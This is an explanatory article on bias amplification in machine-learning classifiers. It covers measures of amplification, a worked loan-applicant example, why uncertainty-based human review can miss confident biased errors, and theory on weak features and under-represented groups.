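# Bias amplification from noisy correlations, and whether reviewing uncertain cases catches it

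## What bias amplification is and how uncertain cases reach a reviewer

Bias amplification happens when a machine-learning model's predictions are more skewed, or more unequal between groups of people, than the data or the task accounts for. A model trained on biased records can therefore be more biased than the records. One common safeguard is to send the cases the model is unsure about to a person, who checks them for fairness before the decisions are final. This may be sensible, but its success depends on whether the biased decisions are among those cases.

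The best-known example comes from photographs of people cooking. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model on imSitu, a collection of pictures, each labeled with a verb for the activity and a noun for whoever performs it. Women were the cook in 67% of the cooking pictures in the training set, but the model labeled the cook as a woman in 84% of new ones.

Simple guessing can produce a jump of that size. Suppose a model can tell the cook's gender in only half the pictures. For the rest, its most accurate guess is always "woman", since that is right two times in three. If it labels all the unclear pictures "woman", the share of cooks labeled "woman" rises to about 84%. This example is hypothetical and may not explain the 2017 model's result, though that model did have plenty to guess about, since its accuracy at naming the activity and filling the roles was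 about 24%.

Cooking is also an extreme case. Amplification averaged 0.050, or five percentage points, across 212 verbs, and only 45.75% of the verbs showed any. The average rose to 0.072 for verbs where one gender accounted for at least 70% of the training pictures.

### Three quantities under one name

Researchers have since used "bias amplification" for three different quantities, and a model can show one of them without the others.

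The plainest is predicting one class too often. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, code the two possible labels as 0 and 1 and take the average of prediction minus label. If half of a lender's applicants default and the model predicts default for 60%, the amplification is 0.10. Groups do not enter into it. (Leino and colleagues trace part of the effect to weak features, inputs that are only slightly predictive and that training weights too heavily.)

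The cooking example shows a tighter link between group and label, which is the most common sense of bias amplification in work on fairness. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) still uses this sense. It examines whether software that scores pupils' work produces a wider gap in high scores between pupils learning English and other pupils than the human scores it learned from.

Bias amplification can also mean a wider accuracy gap, where the model makes more mistakes about one group than about another, regardless of the direction of those mistakes. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, count a gap as amplified when one model shared by both groups produces a larger gap than a separate model for each group would.

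### The directional measure, worked on eighty pictures

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) introduced a measure of how much a model amplifies the link between group and label. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) later adopted it for its experiments. For each group, the measure takes the share of members to whom the model gives the label and subtracts the share who really have it. The difference keeps its sign if the group has the label more often than it would if group and label were unrelated, and changes sign if the group has it less often. The results are then averaged over the groups, and over the labels if there are several.

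Wang and Russakovsky use an example of 80 pictures of people, some painting and some not. The first row below gives their counts, and the model's row is invented.

| | Women (40) | Men (40) | Everyone (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting, in the data | 30 (75%) | 10 (25%) | 40 (50%) |
| Painting, in the model's output | 34 (85%) | 6 (15%) | 40 (50%) |
| Difference | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

Women paint more often than average in these data, so their +0.10 stays the same. Men paint less often than average, so their −0.10 becomes +0.10. The bias amplification is the average of the two, 0.10.

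Suppose the model made the fewest mistakes that could give these totals. It gave the label to four women who were not painting and withheld it from four men who were. It is right about 36 of the 40 women and 36 of the 40 men, so it is equally accurate for both. It predicts painting as often as painting occurs, so it does not overpredict the class either. But the link between gender and painting is stronger in its predictions than in the data. All eight mistakes are about people who go against the pattern, and they affect four in ten of the women who were not painting and four in ten of the men who were.

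The measure is "directional" because it separates two errors that the 2017 score combined. A person's gender can influence the prediction of the activity, or the activity can influence the prediction of gender. Zhao and colleagues had reported, from a second set of pictures, that men made up 70% of the people shown with a keyboard in the training data and over 80% in the model's output. Wang and Russakovsky analyzed the two errors separately and found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men but predicted men too often in pictures of keyboards, so the fault lay in the gender predictor.

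They also found that much of the amplification on that second set came from the model's decision threshold. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, when the true figure was 71.2%. Moving the threshold until the two matched cut the 2017 score from 0.040 to 0.001, lower than the 0.021 achieved by the purpose-built correction that Zhao and colleagues had proposed. A large measured bias can therefore have a small and fixable cause, though this does not make the original finding wrong, since the unadjusted predictions are the ones people receive. Scores also vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, and Wang and Russakovsky found that 25 of 48 recent fairness papers reported a fairness result without error bars.

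A bias amplification score of zero means the predictions are exactly as biased as the labels, and a negative score means the model has reduced the bias, as Hall and colleagues point out. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a model is fair, because the labels may themselves be unjust. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Wang and Russakovsky measured almost no amplification in it at nearly every threshold, but the two racial groups they compared had very different rates of false alarms at all realistic thresholds.

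### An applicant in the wrong postcode

Suppose a loan applicant has a steady income, little debt and no missed payments, and would in fact repay her loan. She applies to a lender in a risky part of the market, where 30% of borrowers default. The lender's model would put her chance of repaying at 0.75 based on her finances alone. But the model also uses her postcode, and the lender has records of only 25 past borrowers there, ten of whom defaulted.

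Ten defaults in 25 is 40%, which is above the 30% average, but three fewer defaults would have put the postcode below it. This is a noisy correlation, a statistical link that is weak, unstable or partly due to chance. Even if we took the 40% at face value and the postcode carried information separate from her finances, the difference would only justify lowering her score from 0.75 to about 0.66, and she would still get the loan. Bias amplification becomes a problem when training gives the postcode more weight than that and her score drops to 0.45 or 0.25.

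A correlation can also mislead when the data support it well. Suppose the defaults followed the closure of a local factory where our applicant never worked. The records would show a real link between postcode and default, but lost wages would explain it, and it would fail for anyone whose wages never depended on the factory. Such a correlation is called spurious because it holds in the training data without reflecting what makes the label true. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes links that exist in the world from links created by data collection. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, so a model that sorts birds by background has learned a real link but will still misclassify a landbird at the seaside. If only the waterbird pictures happened to carry a photographer's signature, the link between signature and bird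 would be an accident of sampling, and more data from the same source would not fix either problem.

Statisticians test whether a correlation is spurious by asking whether the relationship is causal. Machine-learning researchers mostly do not apply this test. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that very few relied on formal causal definitions. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not carry over to new data, because a human would not use it, or because it was harmful. These criteria can give different results for the same correlation, such as the one between postcode and loan default. If that correlation holds up next year, the objection about new data fails, but the objection about harm still applies. The objection that a human would not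 use it might fail too, since a traditional loan officer might well have considered postcode.

A postcode can cause harm mainly because it can be a proxy, a feature that carries information about group membership. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2023), which represents consumers to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), listed postcode, credit history and lower income as data that may overlap with protected characteristics such as race. Removing the explicit group label from a model therefore does not remove all information about the group. The FCA concluded in *A literature review on bias in supervised machine learning* that past decisions, historical exclusion and sampling problems are the main potential source of bias, but that modelling choices, such as which variables to include, can add to it.

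The student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million in a settlement after the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that it used a variable, the Cohort Default Rate, that led to unequal outcomes. Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025), lawyers who wrote about the settlement, describe the variable as an average rate of loan default associated with particular colleges. Using this alleged proxy counts other people's defaults against a graduate, just as using the postcode counts them against our applicant.

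### What a model's uncertainty measures

The models discussed here predict a probability, such as a 0.45 chance of repaying, and a threshold turns that into a decision. For simplicity, we assume the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 0.5.

The probability is useful only if it matches how often applicants repay. A model is calibrated when, for example, one in five of the applicants it scores at 0.20 would repay. A model can be calibrated overall but not for a particular group. Suppose 1,000 applicants receive a score of 0.20 and 200 of them would repay, so the score is accurate overall. Of these applicants, 900 belong to a majority group, in which 150 would repay, and 100 belong to a minority group, in which 50 would. The correct score for the minority group is therefore 0.50. Those 100 people are the lender's most uncertain cases, but the model scores them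 at 0.20 and rejects them all.

This kind of hidden failure seems to be common. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) compared calibration for whole populations with calibration across subgroups, using data from a US Census survey and a 1998 data-mining competition. In most cases, the subgroup measure detected miscalibration that the overall measure missed. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, most of them at Meta, report in *MCGrad* (2025) that methods for correcting this have had limited uptake in industry, partly because someone has to specify the subgroups by hand, which practitioners often struggle to do. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues report in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2026) that developers rarely check calibration even for the population as a whole.

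To turn a probability into an amount of uncertainty, researchers commonly use entropy. For a yes-or-no decision with predicted probability *p*, the formula is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 0.50 and 0 bits at 0 or 1. It falls slowly at first: about 0.97 bits at 0.40 or 0.60, 0.72 at 0.20 or 0.80, and 0.29 at 0.05 or 0.95. With only two outcomes, entropy ranks cases exactly as distance from one half does, so the logarithms add no new information about who is a close call.

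Entropy also does not show whether uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance, or epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of data. Two applicants might both score 0.50 for different reasons. One runs a seasonal shop, and the lender has thousands of similar files, half of which ended in default. The other arrived in the country last year, and the lender has almost no files like his. More records would make the newcomer's score more precise but leave the shopkeeper's unchanged. However, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce even the supposedly irreducible aleatoric uncertainty, so a reviewer might reduce the shopkeeper's by asking for this year's order book.

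*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes the two-way split, arguing that researchers use two words for too many different quantities and, in particular, confuse a model's predictions with the process that generated the data. This matters for review because entropy describes the model's prediction, which may not match reality. With very little data on a group, a model may produce a probability near one half, or it may extrapolate from everyone else and produce 0.05, which has low entropy despite the lack of data.

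### From score to reviewer

The idea of letting a model decline to decide a case dates back to papers from 1970, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). Researchers now call this selective classification, and the share of cases the model decides by itself is its coverage.

1. The model takes in an application and produces a score, the predicted probability of repayment.
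2. Software computes the entropy and compares it with a threshold that the lender chose in advance. A threshold of 0.97 bits corresponds to a review band running from 0.40 to 0.60.
3. Applications inside the band go into a queue. Outside it the model's decision stands, with approval above 0.60 and rejection below 0.40.
4. A loan officer takes each file from the queue, looks at the evidence and perhaps asks for more.
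5. The officer's decision becomes the final one, whether or not it agrees with the model.

Widening the band should leave fewer mistakes among the cases the model decides, but it also lengthens the review queue. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between the reject rate and the error rate, which developers usually plot as a curve. The curve typically covers all errors together, and it can have a different shape for one group than for everyone.

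Designs differ at the fourth step. In what Sargeant and colleagues call selective abstention, the system withholds the uncertain prediction and the officer decides unaided. In selective friction, it shows the prediction with a yellow warning flag. An officer who sees a score of 0.45 may rely on it, but hiding the score also hides any information it held.

The band also has to be in the right place. Entropy peaks at a probability of one half, wherever the lender sets its cut-off. A mainstream bank might approve only applicants with at least a 0.90 chance of repaying, and its closest calls would then have an entropy of 0.47 bits, far below the threshold above. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes starting with the decision and the cost of getting it wrong, and deriving the measure of uncertainty from those. A lender could get much of the benefit by centring the band on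 its cut-off.

For this review to fix biased decisions, the biased errors must fall inside the review band, and the reviewer must correct them.

Our applicant's case shows how the first can fail. If the postcode lowers her score from 0.75 to 0.45, the model would reject her, but her file goes to the loan officer, who may still approve her. If the postcode lowers it to 0.25, the system rejects her outright. This is a confident error, a wrong prediction outside the band, so no one sees it under uncertainty-based review. The second outcome is also more biased than the first. Past a certain point, extra weight on the postcode makes the model more confident in its wrong prediction, so the review can miss the worst-treated applicants.

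The second condition depends on what reviewers do with the file. Both conditions have to hold, so their success rates multiply. If 40% of the biased errors land in the band and reviewers correct half of those, review repairs 20% of the biased errors, less any new errors the reviewers introduce. The officer's task is also harder than it was with the paintings, where anyone could see a brush in the picture. Whether a loan will default is a fact about the future, and as Sargeant and colleagues observe, the human has no better access to it than the model does. A single file also doesn't show a pattern across groups. An officer reading our applicant's file sees sound finances, a middling score and a postcode, and has to work out that the postcode explains the score.

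## Theory: how thresholds and weak features tilt predictions

A model can over-predict a class because doing so improves its accuracy, or because training has given some features too much weight. Leino and colleagues separated these two causes in the most direct account we have of how noisy features amplify bias. Correcting the first kind of over-prediction lowers accuracy, whereas correcting the excess weight can raise it.

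In symbols, their measure of over-prediction is

B(h) = E[h(x) − y]

where h(x) is the prediction for a case with features x, y is its label and E is the average over new cases. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel, so a model that wrongly predicts 1 for a tenth of cases and wrongly predicts 0 for another tenth scores zero. A single training set can also tilt a model by luck. Leino and colleagues therefore call a training method systematically biased only if B differs from zero on average over many training sets.

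### When the features carry little information

Suppose 75% of a lender's borrowers repay, and the lender summarizes each borrower's finances in one index. The index follows a bell curve among borrowers who repay, and another of the same width but centered lower among those who default. Let D be the gap between the two centers in standard deviations. (With many independent features, D is the Mahalanobis distance, which combines all the gaps into one number.) The curves barely overlap when D is 4 but share about 80% of their area when D is 0.5.

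The most accurate classifier starts from odds of three to one that an applicant will repay, and it predicts default only if the index is bad enough to overturn those odds. Measured from the midpoint between the two centers, its cut-off lies at

β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

where p is the share of the common class. At a distance of 0.5 the cut-off is −2.2, but the average defaulter is at −0.25. A defaulter therefore has to look almost two standard deviations worse than the average defaulter before the classifier predicts default. At a distance of 2 the cut-off is −0.55 and the average defaulter is at −1, so the classifier catches most of them.

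Proposition 1 in the paper turns this into a formula for the bias amplification of the best possible classifier:

B = 1 − p − (1 − p) Φ(β + D/2) − p Φ(β − D/2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In our example, Φ(β + D/2) is the share of defaulters the classifier recognizes, and Φ(β − D/2) is the share of repayers it mistakes for defaulters. At a distance of 0.5 these are 0.026 and 0.007, so B is 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.026 − 0.75 × 0.007, or about 0.238. The classifier predicts repayment for 98.8% of applicants, although only 75% repay. The same calculation for other distances gives:

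| Distance between classes | Predicted to repay | Defaulters recognized | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 2.6% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 89.0% | 27.5% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 67.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 95.8% | 98.1% |

At a distance of 0.5, the classifier is barely more accurate than approving everyone, which would be right 75% of the time. If the two classes are equally common, the prior odds are even, so β and the bias amplification are both zero, however weak the features are.

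The classifier's probabilities are unskewed, averaging 75% as they should. The threshold introduces the skew by turning probabilities of 0.73 and 0.99 into the same prediction, much as a model might label every unclear cook a woman. These mistakes can have fairly confident scores. At a distance of 0.5, only about one in ten of the missed defaulters would fall inside a review band of 0.40 to 0.60.

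A lender could move the cut-off until the classifier predicted repayment for exactly 75% of applicants. At a distance of 0.5, it would then identify 38% of defaulters instead of 2.6%, but its accuracy would fall from 75.1% to 68.8%. Some accuracy must be lost because the original cut-off was the most accurate one. But accuracy counts a missed default and a refused good borrower as equally bad, and a lender that loses more from a default may prefer the new cut-off. The skew is therefore unavoidable only if the lender's sole goal is accuracy.

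Leino and colleagues compared the formula with results on four public datasets, using a simple classifier that assumes independent, bell-shaped features. In the diabetes data, where 66% of cases belong to the common class and the distance is 1.15, the formula gives a bias amplification of 0.09, and the measured value was 0.08. In the drug-consumption data, where 78% belong to the common class and the distance is 0.86, the formula gives 0.16, and the measured value was 0.12. The agreement is rough, even though they chose datasets that approximately fit the assumptions. The drug-consumption classifier was also right only 75.6% of the time, below the 78% it would have reached by always predicting the common class, so it was not the best possible classifier, which is what the formula describes.

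### When training gives weak features too much weight

Leino and colleagues use the example of a model that guesses gender from photographs of faces to explain how weak features can tilt predictions. Long hair, eyeliner, purses, smiles and necklaces might each be slightly more common among women, while only a few features, such as neckties and mustaches, point to men. If training gives each weak clue slightly too much weight, the model will label too many people as women, even if half the training pictures show men.

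The test of this idea used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The total is in log-odds, where 0 means a probability of 0.50 and 1.1 means 0.75. The model was trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after every few examples to reduce the error. With unlimited data of this kind, logistic regression would learn the best possible classifier.

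Both classes are equally common in the artificial data, so Proposition 1 predicts no bias amplification and any skew must come from training. Each class has one strong feature that points to it. There are also up to 400 weak features, all pointing to class 1. Like the strong feature for class 1, a weak feature averages 1 in that class and 0 in the other, but it varies much more from case to case. The right weight for a feature in these data is the difference between its two class averages divided by its variance. A weak feature with a variance of 10 should therefore get a tenth of the weight of a strong feature with a variance of 1.

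Small errors in those weights can add up. Suppose there are 256 weak features and training makes each weight too large by 0.01. Each feature averages 0.5 across the two classes combined, so the average log-odds rise by 256 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1.28. A case that should get a probability of 0.50 then gets 0.78. Training could cancel this by lowering the constant by 1.28, so the excess weight tilts predictions only if the constant doesn't fall enough.

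In the experiments, which averaged 100 training runs, gradient descent did give the weak features too much weight. The excess was larger for noisier features and shrank as the training set grew. The tilt toward class 1 followed the same course: it increased with the number of weak features and diminished with more examples. Having many features on one side was not enough, however. With 256 of them, the tilt appeared only once the features were noisy enough, and larger training sets tolerated more noise before it appeared. (Hall and colleagues later found a less tidy pattern in image classifiers, where very small training sets also amplified bias less.)

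The most extreme version had 1,000 weak features and 100 examples. The model predicted class 1 for about 74% of cases instead of 50%, and it was right 74.9% of the time. These figures imply that nearly all its mistakes were wrong predictions of class 1.

Leino and colleagues attribute the tilt to gradient descent itself. It appeared with all five loss functions they tried (the formulas that score a model's errors during training). When they trained logistic regression with L-BFGS, an alternative to stochastic gradient descent, the tilt was weaker and appeared in fewer settings. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes, showed the full tilt with gradient descent but very little with a different training method.

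Excess weight can also arise without gradient descent. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) studies the weights that make the observed labels most probable, whichever algorithm finds them. Statisticians often treat five or ten examples per feature as reasonably safe. In a simulation with 4,000 examples and 800 features, or five examples per feature, the fitted weights centered on about 1.5 times their true values. With weights inflated that much, a true probability of 0.75 would typically be predicted as about 0.84, and one of 0.25 as about 0.16. This inflation affects strong and weak features alike, so it explains overconfidence better than it explains a tilt toward one class.

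Later work suggests that the inflation is fairly general. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) extends the theory to correlated features and reports the same overestimation in subsamples of real data, so the inflation does not require the independent features that Leino and colleagues' analysis assumes. According to *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples* (2023), the overall size of the weights is reliable when the labels are noisy enough relative to the number of features per example. It becomes unreliable when examples are few and the features almost determine the label, because increasing the weights then keeps improving the fit to the training data.

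### Removing the weak features

If excess weight on weak features causes the tilt, removing those features should reduce it without lowering accuracy. Leino and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on seven real datasets and one artificial one, and with deep networks on two image tasks. A deep network's last layer works like a linear model, so they treated the inputs to that layer as the features.

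They compared three repairs. Feature parity removes the least influential features that point to the majority class until both classes have the same number of features. A method they call "experts" keeps only the most influential features pointing to each class. It tries different numbers of features and picks the least biased version among those at least as accurate as the original on the training data. The third repair, ℓ1 regularization, is a standard technique that penalizes the total size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero.

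The experts method usually worked best:

| Dataset | Features | Examples | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 5,966 | 102 | 47.3% | 9.8% | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Smokers | 19,993 | 187 | 47.4% | 8.0% | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Colon | 2,000 | 62 | 23.1% | 22.6% | 58.5% | 58.7% |
| Glioma | 22,283 | 85 | 17.4% | 12.2% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Arcene | 10,000 | 200 | 2.7% | 1.2% | 68.9% | 74.2% |
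| PC/Mac | 1,943 | 3,289 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| Micromass | 1,300 | 571 | 0.68% | 0.69% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Artificial data | 1,002 | 100 | 24.1% | 23.6% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| CelebA (deep network) | 116,412 | 202,599 | 7.7% | 0.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (deep network) | 2,352 | 12,000 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 93.0% | 94.0% |

The CelebA result is the most persuasive. The network, trained on a large collection of celebrity photographs, predicted whether a rater had called the person attractive, and it already worked before its weak features were removed. Removing them eliminated nearly all of its bias amplification and slightly raised its accuracy.

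The prostate result is more dramatic but harder to interpret. The classes were almost evenly split, so the original model's 52.7% accuracy was barely better than chance. The smokers model was no better. A lender would not have used either model, and the repair may help less when a model already works well.

Results on the colon and glioma data improved less. Their common classes made up 64.5% and 69.4% of cases, so part of their skew may be the accurate guessing that Proposition 1 describes, which removing features cannot fix without lowering accuracy. On the colon data, ℓ1 regularization raised the bias to 35.5% and the accuracy to 64.5%, exactly matching a model that always predicts the common class.

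The experts method also had almost no effect on the artificial data, which is odd because Leino and colleagues built that data to show the mechanism. Feature parity did better there, cutting the bias to 17.2% and raising accuracy to 77.9%, while ℓ1 regularization cut the bias to 5.7% but lowered accuracy to 71.4%. A surplus of features on one side also doesn't predict which real datasets have the most bias. In PC/Mac, 60.6% of features pointed to the more common class, and the bias was 1.6%. In smokers, the features were almost evenly divided, at 50.4%, but the bias was 47.4%. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that removing weak features reduces bias than that lopsided features cause it.

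Removing features can also do harm. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows why with a small example. Suppose the true rule is y = 2a + 2b, and a spurious feature s equals a + 2b. The only training example has a = 1, b = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, training puts a weight of 2 on a and 0 on b. With s, it puts a weight of 1 on a and 1 on s, because gradient descent tends toward the solution whose squared weights have the smallest sum, and 1² + 1² is less than 2².

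So the spurious feature s gets half the weight, although a alone would explain the label. Here that happens to help, because s brings in the correct 2b, and removing it would make new predictions worse. If s were a − 2b instead, removing it would make them better. The training example is identical in both cases, so a developer could not tell from it whether removing s would help or hurt.

Khani and Liang found similar gains and losses in photographs. They trained a network on 1,000 CelebA pictures to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the earrings feature lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. For people with earrings but no lipstick, 3.4% of the data, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1%. For people wearing both, it fell from 95.0% to 84.1%. Many people would call that a fairer model, but the gain depended on which feature was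 removed. When they removed hair color and kept earrings, accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%, which fits their proof that a model can rely more on the remaining spurious features.

This warning also applies to the experts method. Its search rejects any version that lowers overall accuracy on the training data, but it would accept one that is more accurate for most people and less accurate for a small group.

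Moving the decision boundary is a less drastic fix because it keeps every feature. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, studied data much like Leino and colleagues', with two classes that have bell-shaped distributions, but made one class rare. When there are many features relative to examples, the model fits the training examples too closely, which hurts the rare class more. In their simulations, as the rare class shrank, its error rate approached 100% while the common class's approached zero. Shifting the boundary by the right amount made the two error rates equal.

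They also proved that, for a certain range of signal strengths, a shifted boundary classifies almost every case in both classes correctly, while an unshifted one misses almost the whole rare class. A classifier can therefore sometimes be accurate without over-predicting the common class. But shifting the boundary does not make the probabilities trustworthy. Even with the best boundary, calibration got worse as the rare class became rarer.

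### From skewed classes to unequal groups

The skew described so far is between classes, such as repayment and default. It becomes bias between groups only if the over-weighted features are correlated with group membership. For instance, the 7.7% figure for CelebA shows that the network called too many people attractive, but not whether it did so more for women than for men.

However, it is easy to imagine the same effect with groups instead of classes. Suppose the lender's model uses our applicant's postcode and dozens of weak features that go with living in her area, such as where she shops, how she pays for her phone and how far she commutes. If training over-weights each of them by 0.05 log-odds against her, 26 such features would lower her score from 0.75 to 0.45, and 44 would lower it to 0.25. Someone inspecting the weights one by one might notice nothing wrong, because each error is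 small.

Moving the cut-off would make approval easier or harder for every applicant, but she would still be as far behind an otherwise identical applicant from another area. Removing the weak features could close the gap, provided the lender checked the effect on each group separately.

Proposition 1 and the artificial data also rely on the simplifying assumption that features are bell-shaped and independent within each class, whereas an applicant's postcode, commute and shopping habits are correlated. Subramonian and colleagues study groups directly and also find that the number of features per example matters. However, *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) describes a general theory of bias amplification as still largely open.

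## Theory: how training on mixed groups disadvantages the smaller one

Training usually minimizes a model's average error over everyone in the data, so a small group has little influence on the result. Bachoc and colleagues analyze this by splitting that average error, the loss, into two parts:

L(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₀(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and L₁ and L₀ are the majority's and minority's contributions to the average error L. If the minority makes up 3% of the data and the model is equally wrong about everyone, L₀ is 3% of L. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers L fastest, which is then almost the direction that lowers L₁ fastest.

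Bachoc and colleagues call a model at which L₁ levels off a "stereotypical predictor", because training would produce it if the minority did not exist. A "representative predictor" is a model at which the whole loss levels off. They prove that when the minority's contribution is small enough, every stereotypical predictor has a representative one close by. Training can therefore come very near a representative predictor without accounting for the minority, and progress from there is slow because the loss is almost flat.

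### A model with one weight

The simplest example has a single weight, x. The majority's loss is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The minority's loss is δ(x − c)²/2, where δ is a small number that reflects the minority's size, and this loss is lowest at x = c. The total loss is lowest at x = δc/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.01, that is about 0.0099c, which is close to the majority's minimum and far from the minority's.

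Training starts at x = −2c, and each step moves x by 0.01 times the slope of the total loss. The number of steps needed to reach the stereotypical predictor at x = 0 grows as the minority shrinks:

| δ | Steps to reach x = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 525 |
| 0.001 | about 759 |
| 0.0001 | about 990 |

Both groups benefit up to that point because x moves toward both c and 0. Further training then helps the minority but hurts the majority. With δ at 0.01, closing 99% of the remaining distance takes about 450 more steps.

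However, those steps reduce the minority's squared error only from c² to 0.98c², because the model has a single weight for both groups. The example therefore explains the delay better than how longer training could make a model fair. Explaining the effect of longer training requires a model with enough weights to fit both groups, in which a small change to the weights can alter many predictions.

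Bachoc and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, a standard image network, using pictures of trucks and far fewer pictures of cars. They trained it on the trucks alone and then on all the pictures. The network needed 469 epochs, or passes through the data, to settle at the representative predictor, although its weights changed by only 0.6%.

That starting point was deliberately unfavorable. In a related comparison, training from a random start brought overall training accuracy above 99% after 100 epochs, and the minority reached the same level after 140. From an unfavorable start, the minority took 600 epochs. The proof of a long delay applies to training that passes through a stereotypical predictor, but doesn't establish how often ordinary training does so.

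### How much extra training the minority needs

Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay in ordinary training by counting the epochs until overall accuracy reached 90%, then the additional epochs until the minority's accuracy reached 90% as well. If overall accuracy reaches 90% after 20 epochs and the minority's after 110, the extra training is 90 epochs, or 450% of the first 20.

| Data | Minority | Share of data | Extra training |
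|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures in ten classes) | One class, cut from 5,000 pictures to 50 | 0.1% | 145% to 450% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same class, cut to 500 | 1.1% | 86% to 275% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same class, cut to 1,500 | 3.2% | 64% to 166% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same class, cut to 4,000 | 8.2% | none |
| Adult (US census records) | Women with high incomes | 3% | 416% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | Bluish pictures | 3% | 45% |

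The ranges for CIFAR-10 cover seven networks. At the strongest imbalance, the smallest network needed the most extra training and the largest needed the least, though the order in between was less regular. A different training algorithm, AdamW, gave similar figures, from 220% to 465%. But the results depend heavily on the accuracy threshold. When it was 99% instead of 90%, the range for the strongest imbalance was only 34% to 70%.

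These minorities also differ from the groups a lender would worry about. In CIFAR-10 the minority is a class of object, and in the census data it is women with high incomes. The census group is therefore defined partly by the correct answer, and a model makes an error on it whenever it wrongly predicts a low income for a woman.

A more serious problem is that the figures measure accuracy on the training data, which a model can raise by memorizing. Bachoc and colleagues also trained XGBoost, which builds a model from many decision trees, on the census data. Its training accuracy for high-income women rose from 55% to 85%. On new data, its accuracy for this group rose from 53% to 60% early on and then stopped improving, so most of the extra training did not help. Meanwhile, overall accuracy on new data fell from 86.8% to 85.8%.

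### Equal numbers, unequal difficulty

Giving each group the same number of examples does not guarantee equal accuracy, because one group may be easier to learn. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) took two pairs of picture categories, one easy to tell apart (flowers and aquatic mammals) and one hard (medium-sized mammals and carnivores). They combined the pairs into a two-class task, with one category from each pair in each class.

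ResNet-18 eventually classified all the training pictures correctly, but it was less accurate on new pictures from the hard pair than on those from the easy pair. Compared with training a separate network on each pair, sharing a network multiplied this gap by about 1.19 across 30 such tasks. With LeNet, a much simpler network, sharing shrank the gap to 0.84 of its size, perhaps because LeNet was too inaccurate on every group for any of them to gain an advantage.

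Bell and Sagun found the same effect in photographs. They trained a network to estimate people's ages, using the same number of pictures and the same mix of ages for every racial group. Sharing a network across groups widened the accuracy gap between faces that annotators had labeled as Black and those in all but one of the other groups. Adding faces labeled as Black until they outnumbered each of the other groups by about 1.6 to one narrowed the gaps. Equal group sizes may therefore be the wrong target if the aim is equal accuracy.

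Subramonian and colleagues turned this comparison into a mathematical theory. Their measure of amplification is the ratio

ADD = |R₂(shared) − R₁(shared)| / |R₂(separate) − R₁(separate)|

where R₁ and R₂ are the two groups' average errors on new cases. Suppose separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14, and a shared model has errors of 0.09 and 0.15. The gap grows from 0.04 to 0.06, so the ratio is 1.5, and anything above 1 counts as amplification. The ratio would also be 1.5 if the shared model's errors were 0.05 and 0.11, although both groups would then be better off. It can also become very large simply because the separate models are almost equally accurate.

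The theory covers a simplified network that forms random combinations of the input features and learns one weight for each combination. The number of combinations represents the size of the network. Subramonian and colleagues derived formulas for each group's error, and simulations closely matched them.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 past borrowers, 500 from each of two groups, and more than 1,000 features for each borrower. The theory predicts that the shared model's gap will be widest when it has about 1,000 weights. At that size it has just enough weights to reproduce every training label, so some weights must take extreme values to fit the noise in those labels. A separate model has only 500 borrowers to fit, so it does worst at 500 weights. The ratio therefore falls below 1 around 500 weights and peaks around 1,000. For much larger models the ratio levels off above 1, and it is especially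 high when the number of features is close to the number of borrowers.

These results do not depend on a smaller group or a spurious correlation. But the simulations gave the two groups different correct weights, as if missed payments predicted default more strongly in one group than in the other, so some of the amplification may come from applying one rule to both groups when each needs its own. The theory also predicts that longer training makes amplification worse in large models, which is hard to reconcile with Bachoc and colleagues' advice to train for longer.

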